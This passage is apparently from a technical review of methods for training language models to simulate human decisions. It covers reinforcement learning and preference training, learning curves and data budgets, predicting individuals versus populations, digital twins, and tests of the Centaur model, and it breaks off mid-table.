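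Reinforcement learning also takes much more computing time. Oh and Gobet list about 80 hours of training on four H100 processors, compared with 5 hours on one A100 for ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage is that the model writes out reasons for each forecast. Its two most common reasoning steps were comparing expected values and mentioning people's dislike of risk, each making up roughly a third of the total. When the researchers replaced the human data with choices that always maximised expected value, the model compared expected values more often, so its reasoning responds to the training data.

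Zhu and colleagues take the results as a sign that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of human choice. The results are weak evidence for this, because Liu and colleagues found that language models already lean towards expected value before fine-tuning. The model's explanations also occasionally mentioned risk aversion when the data no longer showed any, so they may reflect descriptions of people in its pretraining text as much as how people decide.

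How well reinforcement learning works also depends on the starting model. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and the model failed to calculate and compare expected values in its reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning made the same small model about as accurate as the larger one. The researchers doubt that reinforcement learning could produce a new theory, because it mostly brings out ideas the model already has.

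### Training on preferences between answers

Kolluri and colleagues compared other training signals on SocSci210, their collection of survey experiments. They trained a family of models called Socrates on 170 studies and tested them on 40 others. The prompt describes a participant and what that person read, then asks a question, and the model predicts the participant's answer. Unlike Centaur, Socrates starts from instruction-following models, and training changes all their weights.

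The basic version uses the same loss as Centaur, the negative log-likelihood of the person's answer. A second version adds an explanation to each training example, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the answer. The third uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers. For each participant, the researchers picked someone with a different profile who had given a different answer to the same question. The model then learns to favour the participant's own answer, r⁺, over the other person's, r⁻:

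loss = −log σ(β log [F′(r⁺)/F(r⁺)] − β log [F′(r⁻)/F(r⁻)])

F′ is an answer's probability under the model in training, F is its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. If β is 1 and both answers start with a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.69. Raising the probability of the participant's own answer to 0.4 and lowering the other's to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.41.

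The researchers scored individual accuracy by how close the predicted answer was to the real one, as a share of the scale. They also measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, where lower is better. These are the results for the 40 new studies:

| Model | Individual accuracy | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |
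| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned with explanations | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, preference training | 74.0% | 0.181 |

Fine-tuning on answers gave the best distributions, not far from the 0.125 expected from resampling the real participants, but it lowered individual accuracy. This can happen because the accuracy score favours a model that gives everybody a typical answer, even though its simulated population has no variety. For example, if answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always says 3 misses by 1.2 points on average, while one that draws answers from the correct distribution misses by 1.6.

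Preference training raised accuracy on individual choices, but minimizing its loss does not produce the right proportions of answers. If 70% of people say yes to a question, regardless of their profile, and the starting model already predicts 70%, the loss with β at 1 is lowest when the forecast rises to 84%. A smaller β would raise that figure further. In practice, training stops well before that point, but the loss still pushes the model towards overconfidence. Ordinary fine-tuning is better for estimating how a population will respond.

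The explanations did not help on new studies. GPT-4o-mini had written them to justify known answers, so the model learned to imitate plausible stories. In the reinforcement learning study, by contrast, the model reasoned before it made a forecast and was rewarded only if the forecast was accurate.

### Combining several signals

Chiron, the model that Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, learns from three kinds of data at once. They trained low-rank adapters on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for two passes through the data, with a combined loss:

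total loss = prediction loss + 8 × measurement loss + population loss

The prediction loss works like Centaur's. The model sees some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing and predicts answers that the researchers held back. For the measurement loss, the model estimates psychological traits (109 in total), such as anxiety or extraversion, from the same material. The loss is the squared difference between these estimates and reference scores, such as the person's own questionnaire results. Learning to recognise stable traits is meant to help the model predict what a person does next.

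The population loss addresses a shortage of individual participants' answers, since published experiments often report only averages, standard deviations and effects. Ye and colleagues started with answers from several language models and changed as few as possible to make each group match the published figures. They trained Chiron on the resulting 23,191 artificial participants from 63 experiments. Because many participants share the same prompt but give different answers, the model learns to produce a realistic spread of answers.

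Chiron's estimates of Cohen's d were off by 0.22 on average across 25 effects from eight held-out studies, compared with at least 1.25 for the prompted models. It also predicted individual answers more accurately across 29 areas of behaviour and attitudes, with an average score of 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for the prompted models. These results show a large advantage over prompting, but not how Chiron compares with a model fine-tuned on the same records in the ordinary way.

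Published averages and standard deviations are much cheaper than new choice records, but they don't show, for example, whether a population is divided or mostly moderate. If half the participants answer 2 and half answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. Both figures are the same if three quarters answer 3 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5. In Chiron's artificial participants, the pattern of answers behind these figures therefore comes from the language models that wrote the initial answers. A simulator that has to reproduce that pattern accurately still needs records of what individual people chose.

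## Working out how much choice data is enough

How many choice records a simulator needs depends on how noisy people's answers are, how many situations it has to cover and how much people differ. A good model needs far fewer answers than multiplying these factors together would suggest, which can be half a million even for a modest project. A learning curve, which plots test error against the amount of training data, helps to show how many are enough.

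### Why the numbers multiply

Suppose a railway wants to predict what share of passengers will pay extra for a direct train. If the true share for one journey at one price is 70%, an estimate from 84 people is typically off by 5 percentage points. Cutting that to 2.5 points takes 336 people, because halving the error always takes four times as many.

The rate also depends on features of the situation, such as the extra cost, the time saved, the length of the journey and the time of day. With five possible values for each of these four features, there are 5⁴, or 625, combinations, and asking 84 people about each takes 52,500 answers. A fifth feature would raise the number of answers to 262,500. The gambling problems in the choice prediction competitions take twelve numbers to describe, and five values for each would give 244 million combinations.

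If the railway wants separate forecasts for ten groups of passengers, it needs 525,000 answers instead of 52,500. Differences between people matter even when it only needs the average. Suppose half the passengers choose the direct train 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Asking 100 people once each gives an estimate that is typically off by 4.6 points. Asking ten people ten times each also gives 100 answers, but the typical error is 8.8 points, about the same as asking 27 people once each. The ten may include seven from the 95% group, and asking them again doesn't correct that. However often the railway asks the same ten people, its estimate of the average will typically be no more accurate than one from 34 people asked once each.

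In practice nobody collects data for every combination. A model uses answers about some situations to predict others, and it needs fewer answers when more of the right assumptions are built in. Reichman and colleagues point out that if a theory's assumptions match the patterns an unconstrained network would learn, the theory can match the network's accuracy with less data.

### The learning curve for gambles

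Bourgin and colleagues measured this saving on choices13k, the set of 13,006 gambling problems. They held out 20% of the problems for testing and trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the remaining 10,405. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first learned to imitate BEAST, the theory of mental sampling. They repeated the comparison with ten random splits.

When trained on 1% of the training data, or 104 problems, the network had a mean squared error of 0.016 with BEAST (a typical miss of 13 percentage points) and 0.039 without it (20 points). Without BEAST, it was about as inaccurate as a linear regression trained on a hundred times as many problems.

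The advantage of starting from BEAST shrank quickly as the human data grew:

| Share of training data | Problems | Approximate base pay | Reduction in error from starting with BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | $70 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,601 | $1,800 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,202 | $3,600 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,804 | $5,500 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,405 | $7,300 | 0.00002 |

With 4% of the data, or about 416 problems, the network that started from BEAST reached an error of 0.0138. A random forest trained on all 10,405 problems without any theory did slightly worse, at 0.0141. Participants earned $0.75 for 20 problems, so base pay would have been about $290 for the network's data and about $7,300 for the forest's. Some of that saving comes from using a network instead of a forest, but theory clearly makes a small dataset much more useful.

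Training a network to imitate BEAST first might save less choice data on problems that nobody anticipated. Bourgin and colleagues drew choices13k from the same 100,000 problems on which the network had learned to imitate BEAST, so it had already seen BEAST's forecasts for the test problems. Running BEAST takes almost no compute, so a researcher who knows the likely problems in advance can also train a network on BEAST's forecasts for them.

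With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 with BEAST and 0.00947 without it. The theory no longer helped, but the network may still have had more to learn. Removing most of its connections lowered its error from 0.0103 to 0.0091. Bourgin and colleagues take this as a sign that data were still scarce, because a simpler network is less able to fit noise. It is also unclear how much of the remaining error is sampling noise.

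Theory may still help at this scale if the model receives it in another form. Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB, which feeds features from BEAST into decision trees, outperforms deep learning models on large datasets. The published version of their competition paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), also concludes that theory can improve predictions when data are plentiful. This may be because the trees can use BEAST's forecast throughout training, while a network that only starts from BEAST may gradually overwrite it.

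### How many test problems it takes to compare models

A learning curve is only as reliable as the test set used to measure it. When Bourgin and colleagues tested BEAST, its score varied much more between samples of 210 problems, the size of the training set in the 2018 competition, than between samples of about 6,500. This is expected, because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so scores on 210 problems should vary about 5.6 times as much as scores on 6,500.

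The competition used only 60 test problems. Plonsky and colleagues estimated that the runner-up's mean squared error was between 0.00135 lower and 0.00175 higher than the winner's. The midpoint of that range is 0.0002 higher, and the margin of error is nearly eight times as large. Shrinking the margin to 0.0002 would take 60 times as many problems, or about 3,600. With 210 problems, the margin would be about 0.0008. That is small enough to detect a difference as large as the 0.0013 between the winner and BEAST, but too large to rank closely matched models.

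A small test set can still identify a poor model. Sixty problems were enough to show that the only entry without any behavioural theory, which came 16th out of 20, was worse than the winner. But 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner, so their order could easily have been different with another 60 problems.

The log score has the same difficulty. Suppose 70% of people choose the direct train, and one model predicts 70% while another predicts 65%. The first model scores better by only 0.0056 nats on average, but the difference on a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only with about 1,400 people, each answering once.

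### The learning curve for a language model

A language model starts with much more knowledge than a network with random weights, so its learning curve has a different shape. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned their models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training data in Psych-101, the collection of 160 experiments. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones, and the adapter settings stayed the same.

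Their 14-billion-parameter model improved by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats with the four successive doublings, a total of 0.046. Before fine-tuning it scored 0.647, and with all the data it scored 0.509, a total improvement of 0.138. The first sixteenth must therefore account for the other 0.092, or two thirds of the total:

| Share of training data | Approximate participants | Error (nats) | Improvement on the row above |
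|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.647 | – |
| 1/16 | 3,400 | 0.555 | 0.092 |
| 1/8 | 6,800 | 0.539 | 0.016 |
| 1/4 | 13,500 | 0.526 | 0.013 |
| 1/2 | 27,000 | 0.517 | 0.009 |
| All | 54,000 | 0.509 | 0.008 |

Oh and Gobet's appendix plots the curve without listing its values, so the errors for the four partial datasets come from this arithmetic. Rounding could change them by about 0.002, but the first sixteenth of the data would still account for between 65% and 69% of the total.

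The first 3,400 participants, about 21 per experiment, therefore improved the model about 90 times as much per participant as the last 27,000 did. Each doubling of the number of participants gained on average about a fifth less than the one before, so another 54,000 people in the same experiments might lower the error by about 0.006 nats. That would raise the typical probability the model assigns to the choice actually made from 60.1% to 60.5%.

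Some of the large first gain probably has little to do with psychology. In one task, where people choose between two described gambles, the original model scored 1.01 nats, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by guessing. It could improve a lot just by learning the answer format and becoming less confident. After fine-tuning on all the data, it scored 0.60. Learning how people differ from a sensible guess may take many more records than correcting these basic mistakes.

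### More people or more kinds of experiment

Each of Oh and Gobet's subsets includes all 160 experiments, so their curve shows the value of having more people per experiment, but not of having more kinds of experiment, which the researchers suspect matters more.

Their evidence for this is indirect. The eight models that differed by only 0.028 nats on familiar experiments differed by 0.244 on the eighteen new ones, which come from Psych-201. The next table shows how far each model gets from random guessing (0%) to perfect prediction (100%), which makes different tasks easier to compare:

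| Model | New people, familiar experiments | New games of learning which option pays more | New tasks with language, attention or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 46% | 32% | 28% |
| 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 48% | 38% | 49% |

Psych-101 contains many games in which people learn which option pays more, and on games of this kind even the small fine-tuned model beats the large original one. The small model falls far behind on the language, attention and arithmetic tasks, which have less in common with the training data.

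Fine-tuning can even make predictions worse on an unfamiliar task. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a colour word appears. Fine-tuning raised the error of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on this test from 0.28 to 0.63 nats. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best original model on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

These results show that more data from familiar experiments doesn't guarantee accuracy in new ones. They don't show how much adding experiments would help, because larger models were also better at the new tasks before any fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet suggest varying the number of experiments instead of the number of participants. One could, for example, train models on about 3,400 people from 20, 40, 80 or 160 experiments and test each model on the same new tasks. If the error fell steadily as the number of experiments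 rose, it would be worth paying for data from more experiments.

The records also have to suit the task. Socrates, the model that Kolluri and colleagues trained on 2.9 million answers to survey experiments, did far worse than random guessing when Oh and Gobet tested it on Psych-101. Its 14-billion-parameter version had an average error of 8.65 nats, while random guessing would score about 0.98. Oh and Gobet suggest that Socrates learned how answers vary across a population, which is little help in predicting one person's choices over a long series. An error that large probably also means that training had left the model assigning little probability to answers in Psych-101's format.

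### What activity logs add

Companies that log their users' actions have far more data than any laboratory. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, used 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million people who played 4-in-a-row on their phones. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of 36 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. About 12 quadrillion positions are possible before the game ends, so even this dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

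The researchers trained 25 networks on 90% of the games, increasing the size until a larger network no longer predicted moves better. The largest had an error of 1.87 nats per move, which means it typically gave the move a person made a probability of 15%. It did equally well on validation and test games, so overfitting was not a problem. They treat its score as an estimate of the noise ceiling. They varied the size of the network but not the amount of data, so the study doesn't show how many moves were necessary.

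A psychological model of planning did 0.30 nats worse than the network but could be fitted with much less data. Kuperwajs and colleagues checked how well each set of parameters fitted using only 100,000 moves at a time, little more than 0.1% of the training data, and found that precise enough. The large test set helped them compare versions of the model. One change lowered its error by 0.031 nats with a standard error of 0.0002, which is more precise than a typical laboratory study could achieve.

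Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LUMOS*, did vary the amount of data. They trained a model to predict a week of activity by users of Dream11, an Indian sports platform with logs from 250 million people. In nine training runs with between 2.5 and 50 terabytes of data, the error followed this curve, where D is the amount of data:

loss = 0.507 × D^(−0.048)

Each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.048), or 0.967, a reduction of 3.3%. Lowering the loss by 10% would take nine times as much data.

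Nigam and colleagues found that the loss depends only weakly on the amount of data, and they suggest that user behaviour may therefore take less data to learn than language. The dependence would also be weak if most of the remaining loss were unpredictable noise, or if their model, with only 7 million parameters, had little room to learn more. We can't tell from the formula which explanation is right. It has no term for unpredictable noise and implies that enough data would reduce the loss to zero, which is impossible if people are partly unpredictable.

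Logs like these mostly add depth, since all 82.8 million moves come from one game and the Dream11 data come from one platform. They could be ideal for predicting what the same users will do there next, but they may not help predict a different kind of decision.

### Setting a budget

The railway should first check whether it needs a simulator. The winner of the 2018 competition only matched the average of about 24 people. If the railway has only 20 journeys to consider, it could get similar accuracy by asking 24 people about each, which takes 480 answers. A simulator is more useful if there are hundreds of journeys, or if nobody knows yet which ones will matter.

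If it does build one, it can start with a pilot. For example, it could ask four people about each of 500 journeys for training, and 40 people about each of another 100 for testing. No one should be in both groups. At choices13k's base pay rate, these 6,000 answers would cost $225.

The next step is to plot the learning curve by training on random quarters and halves of the training data, and on all of it. Suppose the error is 0.640 nats with 500 answers, 0.620 with 1,000 and 0.606 with 2,000. The second doubling reduced the error by 30% less than the first. If each further doubling helps 30% less than the one before, three more would bring the error to about 0.585 nats. They would require 14,000 more answers, at a cost of $525. A forecast from only three points is shaky, so it would be safer to double the data one step at a time and update the curve after each step.

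The railway also needs to know how much further the predictions could improve. It can estimate the noise ceiling by predicting each test answer from the proportion of the 40 people who gave it. This estimate is about 0.01 nats too optimistic if it counts the person's own answer and about 0.01 too pessimistic if it leaves that answer out, so the ceiling should be roughly halfway between the two results. Suppose it is 0.57. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the curve would level off at about 0.573, so more data of the same kind could close most of the gap. If the curve had already flattened at 0.60, buying more of the same data would waste money.

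The pilot can also show which data to buy. The railway could train one model on 250 journeys with four answers each and another on 500 journeys with two answers each. Both use 1,000 answers, so any clear difference in error comes from how the answers are spread across journeys. To test breadth, the railway could leave a whole category, such as overnight journeys, out of the training data and see how well the model predicts those choices.

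| Result of the pilot | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The curve is still falling, and 500 journeys with two answers each work better | Add journeys, with a few people on each |
| The curve is still falling, and both versions work equally well | Add people or journeys, whichever is cheaper |
| The error is much higher for categories left out of training | Collect answers for more categories |
| A theory's forecasts clearly lower the error | Use the theory and plot the curve again before buying data |
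| The curve is flat but well above the ceiling | Try another model or record more about each choice |
| The curve is flat and close to the ceiling | Stop collecting |

Adding a theory's forecasts is often the easiest thing to try, but the choice of theory matters a lot. Plonsky and colleagues trained random forests on 182 problems with described gambles and gave each forest the forecasts of a different theory. With BEAST's forecasts, the forest predicted about as well as the average of 17 people. With forecasts from a noisy version of prospect theory, it did about as well as the average of 8. With the priority heuristic, which assumes that people compare gambles one feature at a time, it matched the average of only 4. BEAST's forecasts were the most useful even though its main assumptions are about feedback, which these problems didn't give. Each forest predicted better than the theory whose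 forecasts it used.

The railway can also learn more from each answer by choosing its questions carefully. Reichman and colleagues recommend active learning and optimal experimental design when data are scarce. In active learning, a program typically picks the questions for which the current model's predictions are least certain. Optimal experimental design can pick the questions for which rival models' predictions differ most.

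Changing the amounts in a gamble can reduce the number of people needed to tell two models apart. The two versions of prospect theory that made the same predictions for every toss with equal stakes also make similar predictions for a choice between a certain $50 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. One predicts that 64% of people will take the $50, and the other predicts 54%. If the amounts are raised to $200 and $400, the predictions are 88% and 63%. About an eighth as many people can then be enough to separate the two versions, although paying out real winnings would cost more.

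These methods are for choosing training questions. The test set should remain a random sample of the journeys passengers actually face, because a score on unusually difficult or informative questions would not show how accurate the simulator will be in use.

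## Predicting a particular person instead of a population

A railway that sets fares only needs to know what share of passengers will pay extra for a direct train, but an app that recommends trains to one passenger has to predict that passenger's choice. A simulator that gets the share exactly right can still be useless for the app, because it may not predict which passengers will pay.

Suppose half the passengers pay for the direct train on 90% of their journeys, and the other half on 10%. Overall, they pay on 50% of journeys, and all three of these simulators predict that correctly:

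| Forecast for the first half | Forecast for the second half | Average forecast | Error for individual choices (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 2.08 |

All three simulators get a perfect score on a test of overall choice rates, even though the first leaves out the differences between people and the third reverses them. Checking whether the simulated passengers vary as much as real ones would rule out the first simulator but not the third. To rule out the third, researchers have to compare each forecast with the choices of the person it is about.

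### Borrowing information from other people

The most direct way to learn someone's choice rate is to ask them the same question many times. If the true rate is 50%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 independent choices. Ten different fares would take 1,000 choices, and the passenger would be bored or repeating remembered answers long before the end.

Other people's records can greatly reduce this number. If a simulator has learned from other passengers that the two groups exist, it can infer from a single payment that someone has an 82% chance of paying again. One earlier choice lowers the average error from 0.69 to 0.47 nats, and three lower it to 0.37. Knowing the person's group for certain would lower it to 0.33.

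People rarely fall into such neat groups, so statisticians often assume a shared average from which each person deviates. A simple version of this estimates a person's choice rate as

(n × own rate + k × average rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of choices the person has made, and k is the weight given to the average rate, which is smaller when people differ more. Suppose the average rate is 70% and individual rates typically differ from it by 17 percentage points, which makes k about 6. If a passenger has paid for the direct train on two of four journeys, the estimate is 62%. If they have paid for it on 20 of 40, the estimate is 53%.

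A cognitive model can also be fitted to individuals by giving each person their own parameters, such as loss aversion. The fitting procedure keeps each person's value close to the average unless their choices are clear evidence of a different one. If someone turns down one coin toss, the model's predictions for that person change for every gamble with a possible loss. The disadvantage is that the model predicts unusual people will act like average people until it has been fitted to many of their choices.

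A language model can use a person's earlier choices without explicit parameters, because those choices are in the transcript it receives. It can also use facts such as the person's age and nationality, their questionnaire answers, or a long interview with them.

For the 2018 choice prediction competition, Plonsky and colleagues picked 30 of 240 participants at random and asked competitors to predict each one's choices on five gambling problems. Competitors could use that person's 625 choices on 25 other problems, along with other people's choices on the five being predicted. Few real applications have that much data on each person.

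### What a short description adds

Demographic facts are much easier to collect than hundreds of choices. Binz and colleagues tested whether these facts help language models predict individual responses in Psych-201, their large collection of experiment transcripts. Before each transcript, they added a short interview in which the participant gave their age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available.

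The personal facts changed predictions by a Cohen's d of between −0.02 (slightly worse) and 0.02 (slightly better). By comparison, fine-tuning on human choices had improved predictions on new tasks by 0.28. The personal facts made little difference even in studies of child development, where behaviour is known to change with age.

One possible reason is that the transcripts already contain the person's earlier choices. Once someone has made 50 choices in a game, knowing their age may improve predictions little. Personal facts could still help predict the first few choices, but an average over all responses would mostly hide this. Another possible reason is that nobody had trained these models to connect personal facts with behaviour in experiments.

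However, training alone may not solve the problem. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how individuals rate texts. Compared with using the text alone, adding demographic attributes slightly improved predictions of new ratings by people in the training data, possibly because a particular combination of attributes can identify someone whose ratings the model has already learned. For people outside the training data, the improvement was negligible.

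Socrates, the model trained on survey experiments, always receives a demographic profile. On new studies, its best version for predicting individuals scored 74.0%, compared with 72.9% before fine-tuning. In a separate test, Kolluri and colleagues trained on some of the participants in a study and predicted the others. Training on 10% of participants raised accuracy from 71% to 75%, and using more participants added little.

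These percentages include partial credit for near misses, so predicting 3 for someone who answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate. This scoring favours predictions near the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people's answers and 0.195 for the smaller Socrates model. GPT-4o nevertheless predicted individuals' answers more accurately than that model did after ordinary fine-tuning.

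Kolluri and colleagues did not test Socrates without the profiles, so the results don't show how much demographics help. Fine-tuning brought the predicted distributions within demographic groups closer to the real ones, by 28.5% on average. This improvement is in predicting groups rather than individuals, and some of it probably comes from the model learning how people in general answer such questions.

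### Interviews and long questionnaires

A much richer description of a person can improve predictions, at least for some kinds of answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games with real money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later.

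The researchers have since updated the study with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it different kinds of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would, always withholding the answers it had to predict:

| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
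| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone would match 59.3% of the survey answers, so demographics again added almost no information about the individual. Using the interview closed half the gap between that baseline and people's consistency in their own answers, and using the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of it.

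A simulator can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 79% of the time. A simulator that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88% of the time.

These results are compatible with those of the Psych-201 test because the two studies measure different things. Park and colleagues count exact matches on questions about politics, religion, family and similar topics, which people may well have discussed in the interview. Binz and colleagues score the probability of each response in an experiment, and add only a few facts to a record of earlier responses. Socrates predicts single answers to survey experiments, and its scoring gives credit for near misses, so its 74.0% is not comparable with the 72.8% here.

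The interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to roughly four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers had already removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview.

Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, for a total of about $63,000. A shorter interview might be enough for many purposes. With a random 80% of each transcript removed, the simulations still matched 67.1% of answers, keeping about three quarters of their improvement over simulations based on demographics.

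Self-reports can also replace some training data. With the interview and survey answers, Claude predicted slightly more answers correctly than decision trees trained on roughly 840 other participants' answers to the same questions (72.6%). Training on other participants' answers still helps, since fine-tuning a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on them raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when it had the interview and survey answers. With only demographics, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%.

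None of the extra information improved predictions of people's choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations' error. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so the games aren't too noisy to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

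Other researchers have built simulations of individuals, often called digital twins, from questionnaires. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for an average of 2.4 hours each. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the resulting twins are about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. In Park and colleagues' survey, though, always predicting the most common answer would be 75% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

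*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both new questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites the results as evidence that twins' answers correlate only weakly with those of their human counterparts. Accuracy can be high even when this correlation is weak. If 72% of people say yes to a question and every twin says yes, the twins are right 72% of the time, but their answers don't identify who will say no.

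### Following the same people across tasks

If descriptions don't predict what people do with real money, their past behaviour might. Since most existing records cover each person in only one experiment, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, using twelve tasks in four domains:

- In the reward-learning tasks, people discover by trial and error which options pay best.
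- In the trade-off tasks, they choose between gambles, decide between money now and money later, and draw cards until they stop or lose their winnings.
- In the structure tasks, they sort figures into categories, estimate a quantity and pick the odd one out.
- In the social tasks, they contribute to a group project and divide money with someone else.

Each person did all three tasks in two randomly assigned domains. About 100 people completed each pair of domains.

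The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Psych-101 to make a small version of Centaur, then trained it further on the new records. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, predicts a person's choices in one task from their choices in another task and descriptions of both. They tested it on people who were not in the training data.

Cross-Centaur predicted choices better than the small Centaur did, even when the person's history came from a different domain. However, the extra training could have taught it how people in general behave in these tasks. To find out whether the personal history mattered, Asano and colleagues replaced it with a stranger's history from the same task. The table shows how much lower the error was, in nats, with the person's own history:

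| Domain of the predicted choices | History from the same task | From another task in the same domain | From a different domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Trade-offs | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

How someone handles one trade-off therefore helps predict how they will handle another, but is almost no help in predicting how they will divide money with a stranger. Asano and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether a person's score on a trait was above or below the median. For risk-taking in the trade-off tasks, the classifiers were right 75% of the time when the history came from another trade-off task, but only 48% of the time when it came from a different domain, which is no better than chance.

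People may still have traits that carry over between domains. Only about 20 people in the test set had completed any given pair of domains, so the study could easily have missed a weak connection. The model also sees the person's earlier choices in the second task, which leaves less for their history from the first domain to add. However, the same method found transfer within domains.

Cross-Centaur's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left a task out of the new training data, Cross-Centaur still beat the small Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks, but mostly by less than 0.01 nats.

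### Fitting a separate model to each person

Since a personal history is most useful within its own domain, the best way to predict someone's moral choices may be to first collect some of their other moral choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate model to each person's decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One dataset had about 383 usable decisions from each of 15 people, and another had about 330 from each of 40 people.

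Patients in the first dataset differ in how many children depend on them, how many decades of life they would gain, how much they drink and how many violent crimes they have committed. With three possible values for each feature, there are 81 different patients and 3,240 possible pairs. The model reduces the problem by giving each value of each feature a score, written h:

P(A gets the kidney) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

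The sum is over the features, and σ turns the difference in total scores into a probability. Suppose a person gives patients scores of 0, 1.0 and 1.1 for having no, one or two children, so having any children matters much more than how many. If patient A has one child, and patient B has none but would gain more years of life, worth 0.6 points, the difference is 0.4 and the person gives A the kidney with a probability of 60%.

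Only differences between scores matter, so the simplest version has eight numbers to estimate. The model also requires each feature's scores to keep rising or keep falling, which rules out many implausible patterns. In a more flexible version, one feature can change the scores of the others. For example, the years of life gained mattered to one participant only if the patient had no children.

Trained on 70% of each person's decisions, the model correctly predicted 90% of the rest in both datasets. Logistic regression, which assumes that each extra child or drink counts equally, did about as well, at 90% and 89%. Cousins and colleagues also trained the models on 10 to 100 choices per person and report that theirs needed fewer choices than the others to become accurate. The advantage was clearest for artificial decision-makers programmed to follow simple rules. The model is designed to find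 rules of that kind, so this is weaker evidence about real people.

The researchers' larger goal is AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people want. An AI system that learns someone's preferences from their choices may go badly wrong if its model of how they decide is poor. With the researchers' model, people could look at the scores and object if, say, a patient's drinking counted more than they thought it should. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand or trust the models.

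The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so it cannot represent someone who usually favours A over B, B over C and C over A, as real people sometimes do. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore describe an idealised version of a person's decisions. That would be a flaw in a forecast, but someone may want this from an AI system that decides on their behalf.

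## Testing whether a simulator behaves like people

The easiest test of a simulator is to predict the choices of new participants in experiments it has trained on. Harder tests change the story that participants read, the structure of the task or the whole domain. The hardest is open-loop simulation, in which the simulator completes an entire experiment by basing each choice on its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. Most of the evidence concerns Centaur, the language model fine-tuned on 160 experiments, because its developers made it public and several other groups have since tested it.

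### New stories, structures and domains

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on three experiments, each further from its training data than the last. These are the errors in nats:

| What changed | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
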